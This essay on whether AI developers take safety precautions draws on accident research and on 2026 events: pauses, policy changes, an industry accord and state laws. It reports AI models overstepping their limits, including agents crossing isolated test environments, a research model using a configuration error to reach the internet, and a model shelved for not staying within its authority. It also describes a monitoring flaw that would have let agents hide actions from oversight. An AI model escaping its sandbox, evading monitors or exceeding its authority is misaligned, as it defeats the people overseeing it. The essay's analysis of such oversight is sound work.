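In 2019, LeCun trusted people to take precautions. In the thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he said one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of a superintelligent machine's objective. Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM, asked why anyone would build machines that don't share human values. Russell answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time."

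One of his examples was Google's photo software, which in 2015 labelled the programmer Jacky Alciné and a friend, who are Black, as gorillas. Nobody at Google wanted the insult, but engineers usually train such software to make as few errors as possible in total, which gives this error no more weight than mistaking a spaniel for a terrier.

Russell's other example was Facebook, which for years showed people whatever they were most likely to click on. Clicks are easy to count and roughly track interest, but misleading headlines get them too. According to LeCun, the company dropped that objective, limited clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from leaked documents, that Facebook had begun giving extra weight to comments and reshares in 2018, and that its own researchers found this rewarded angry and false posts. The newspaper also reported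 that Mark Zuckerberg resisted some proposed remedies because they might reduce how much people interacted on the site. Facebook disputed the account. If the account is right, the company corrected a bad objective but introduced a new fault and hesitated to fix it for commercial reasons.

Bengio asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would "act stupidly (more likely, greedily for their own power)" and release a dangerous AI. Training people better might prevent a release caused by ignorance, but it would not prevent one motivated by greed, which Bengio thought more likely.

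### Why competent people neglect safeguards

Stupidity explains few of the disasters that sociologists have studied closely. Charles Perrow based the theory in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984) on the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed the valve was shut. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply. The faults were small, and the operators' decisions made sense given what they could see.

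Perrow argued that such accidents will eventually happen in any system whose parts interact in ways the designers didn't foresee and where one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safeguards may not help, because each adds another part that can interact with the rest. OpenAI's test environments in July 2026 fit this description fairly well, since an ordinary store of software packages became a channel between agents that were supposed to be isolated. But the theory is hard to test, because a plant that has run safely for 30 years could still have an accident later.

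Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how people get used to a warning. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design allowed for no damage to the rings, but from 1981 some came back from flights eroded by hot gas. Engineers and managers studied the damage, judged it tolerable because the shuttle had landed safely each time, and did so again when it got worse. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In January 1986 Challenger took off in unusually cold weather, a joint failed and all seven astronauts died. Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed the agency's procedures, so stricter obedience to the rules would not have saved the crew.

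Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in June, when staff let the ExploitGym test continue despite an alarm. By then they had seen weeks of odd behaviour without any known harm to outsiders.

People also monitor less carefully when a computer is monitoring for them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that warned them of problems and was nearly always right. When the aid missed a problem, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid.

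AI companies now rely heavily on such aids. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has software that inspects a model's activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. When staff receive a serious alert, they must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This good rule reverses the presumption that let the test continue in June, but it takes effect only after an alert. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, reviewing OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Those actions would have triggered no alert, and Skitka's students show that people tend to assume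 nothing is wrong when an aid gives no warning.

### The price of waiting

The people in these cases were trying to be safe. Competition can lead a company to leave out a safeguard on purpose.

Suppose another month of testing would cost a company $20 million in sales and lower the risk of a disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would cost the company $1 billion, the month saves it an expected $10 million, which is less than the lost sales. If the disaster would also cost everyone else $50 billion, the month saves society as a whole an expected $510 million. A well-run company that counts only its own losses will still release the product now. Economists call the harm to outsiders an externality, and Russell pointed out in the thread that ignoring it is the same problem as a badly specified objective.

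Most of the $20 million goes to rivals who don't wait. If a rule made all of them wait too, customers would have nowhere else to go, and a month's delay might cost the company only $2 million. Testing would then be worthwhile for the company, even if it still cared nothing about outsiders.

Even experienced engineers can fail to take a known precaution. In a hurry to match a new Airbus, Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor, although everyone in aviation knows that a sensor can fail. Boeing also assured airlines that their pilots would not need expensive simulator training. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

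### Organisations that seldom fail

Aviation is nevertheless the best evidence for optimism. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, which had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory predicted. These included air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier, young crews land jets on a short, moving deck among fuel and bombs. Anyone on deck, however junior, can stop a landing. A seaman on the Carl Vinson once reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. Officers diverted the aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they held a ceremony to commend the seaman.

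That helps counter the drift Vaughan described, because a crew that celebrates small alarms is less likely to get used to them. Civil aviation has similar habits. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Independent investigators study every airline crash and publish what they find, and regulators can ground an unsafe type everywhere, so no airline gains an advantage by continuing to fly it. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on an American passenger airline killed more than one person.

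A regional jet and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport had come within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times in a little over three years. These incidents had been reported, but nobody had acted on the pattern.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and concluded that Perrow's explained it better. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear on the fence, mistaking it for an intruder. The sabotage alarm, itself a precaution, created a danger by setting off the wrong bell at an airfield in Wisconsin. Pilots of nuclear-armed jets prepared to take off, and were stopped only by luck and the initiative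 of an officer who drove onto the runway.

Even so, the Berkeley group showed that people can run dangerous systems far better than Perrow's theory suggests. It is less clear whether AI companies could do the same. An aircraft carrier's crew repeats one operation thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months, and what staff have learned about one model may not hold for the next. The Berkeley group also chose organisations that already had good records, so its work doesn't show how many organisations succeed when they try to become reliable.

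### A pledge withdrawn

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew that unconditional promise.

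Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they could help anyone make a weapon, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Governments had done little, and some safeguards were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had described its strictest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

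Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, which might make the world less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

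The argument has some merit, since a company that waits alone pays the whole $20 million and may not prevent the disaster. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody waits. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The February policy still promises a delay if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all its serious competitors have strong safeguards and it has fallen behind them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to skip precautions is greatest.

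Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with goals that it describes as non-binding and grades itself on. These goals have some value. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of them in October, nearly three months early, by building an automated system that finds ways around its bioweapons filters at least as well as the outside hackers it pays to do so. But Anthropic can drop a non-binding goal, just as it dropped the pledge.

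### The pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after the July breaches. In August OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models it planned to release, and it delayed its largest planned run for longer. Help Net Security reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays, and that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

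In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their own enclosures, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses that they themselves had reported.

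One flaw OpenAI found was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its developers had fixed the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they didn't release a new version then, so for months the fix protected hardly anyone.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests. This is close to what Pinker predicted, since engineers tested a system, disliked the results and did not release it.

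These decisions count against the view that competition makes caution impossible. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. OpenAI wants credit for the sacrifice, but publicity alone does not easily explain two interrupted training programmes and a cancelled release.

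### Promises and laws

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee this work. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

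A voluntary promise can still change what a company does. In October Anthropic agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic can redact some kinds of confidential information in METR's reports but can't forbid their publication. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes such arrangements but complains that the AI companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised.

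The European Union's legal requirements go furthest. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that make general-purpose models to document them. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model, order its withdrawal, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

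The United States had no comparable federal law by late November. The lawyer Tam, in *United States*, describes several bipartisan bills that would require audits or ways to shut dangerous systems down, but Congress has passed none of them. California, however, has required large developers since January 2026 to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while letting the government check their claims. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, usually requires reports within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law that will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

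Penalties under New York's RAISE Act reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, about 27,000 times the larger penalty, when it sold shares to the public in November. The fine alone won't deter such a company, but having to report an incident within three days might. Officials are preparing to enforce the law, and the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that California published recommendations the next day for a stronger law, with safety standards and emergency powers.

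Mowshowitz doubts that risk reports and audits will constrain companies, because a company can follow the letter of the rules without serving their purpose. This is a serious weakness in laws that leave the choice of safeguards largely to the companies. But even a modest rule can help if it applies to every company, because obeying it then puts a company at less of a disadvantage to its competitors.

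### Foresight or correction after harm?

LeCun was confident because he expected people to correct a system when its bad effects appeared. OpenAI's September pause was a correction of this kind. Its August slowdown was only partly a correction, because *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the breach of Hugging Face and early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach a critical level of hacking ability. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to foresight because the tests came before the release, although OpenAI had by then learned from experience what can happen when a model exceeds its authority.

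Anthropic gave a better example at the end of November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safeguards weren't good enough by then. Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Eadicicco's (2026) *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. UA.News adds that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety, security and compliance, with more than 100 other employees to follow, though smaller research projects continue.

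During the delay, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many may have been trivial, but the fixes show that ordinary precautions work when a company makes time for them. They also show how much of this work one of the most safety-conscious developers had left undone while it was working at full speed.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic would have delayed without the summer's breaches. It had loosened its policy in February, before it knew about the January break-in. By November it knew about all four cases and was doing more than its policy clearly required. The incidents or the growing power of the models may explain the change, and their effects are hard to separate.

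If companies mostly correct themselves after harm, the claim that precautions can prevent the danger holds only for accidents that people notice and can still respond to. It could extend to worse dangers if companies acted before harm occurred, and they sometimes do. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons as a precaution, although it wasn't certain that its models had crossed the relevant threshold. It says the safeguards came at a reasonable cost.

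Developers have taken precautions less far when they have to give up more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for laws that would slow AI development, because the risks depend on the choices of those who build it, and he calls the competitive race to the bottom "very real". He proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors, so that AI can't improve itself faster than people can follow. Anthropic, acting alone, has adopted a 14-day wait.
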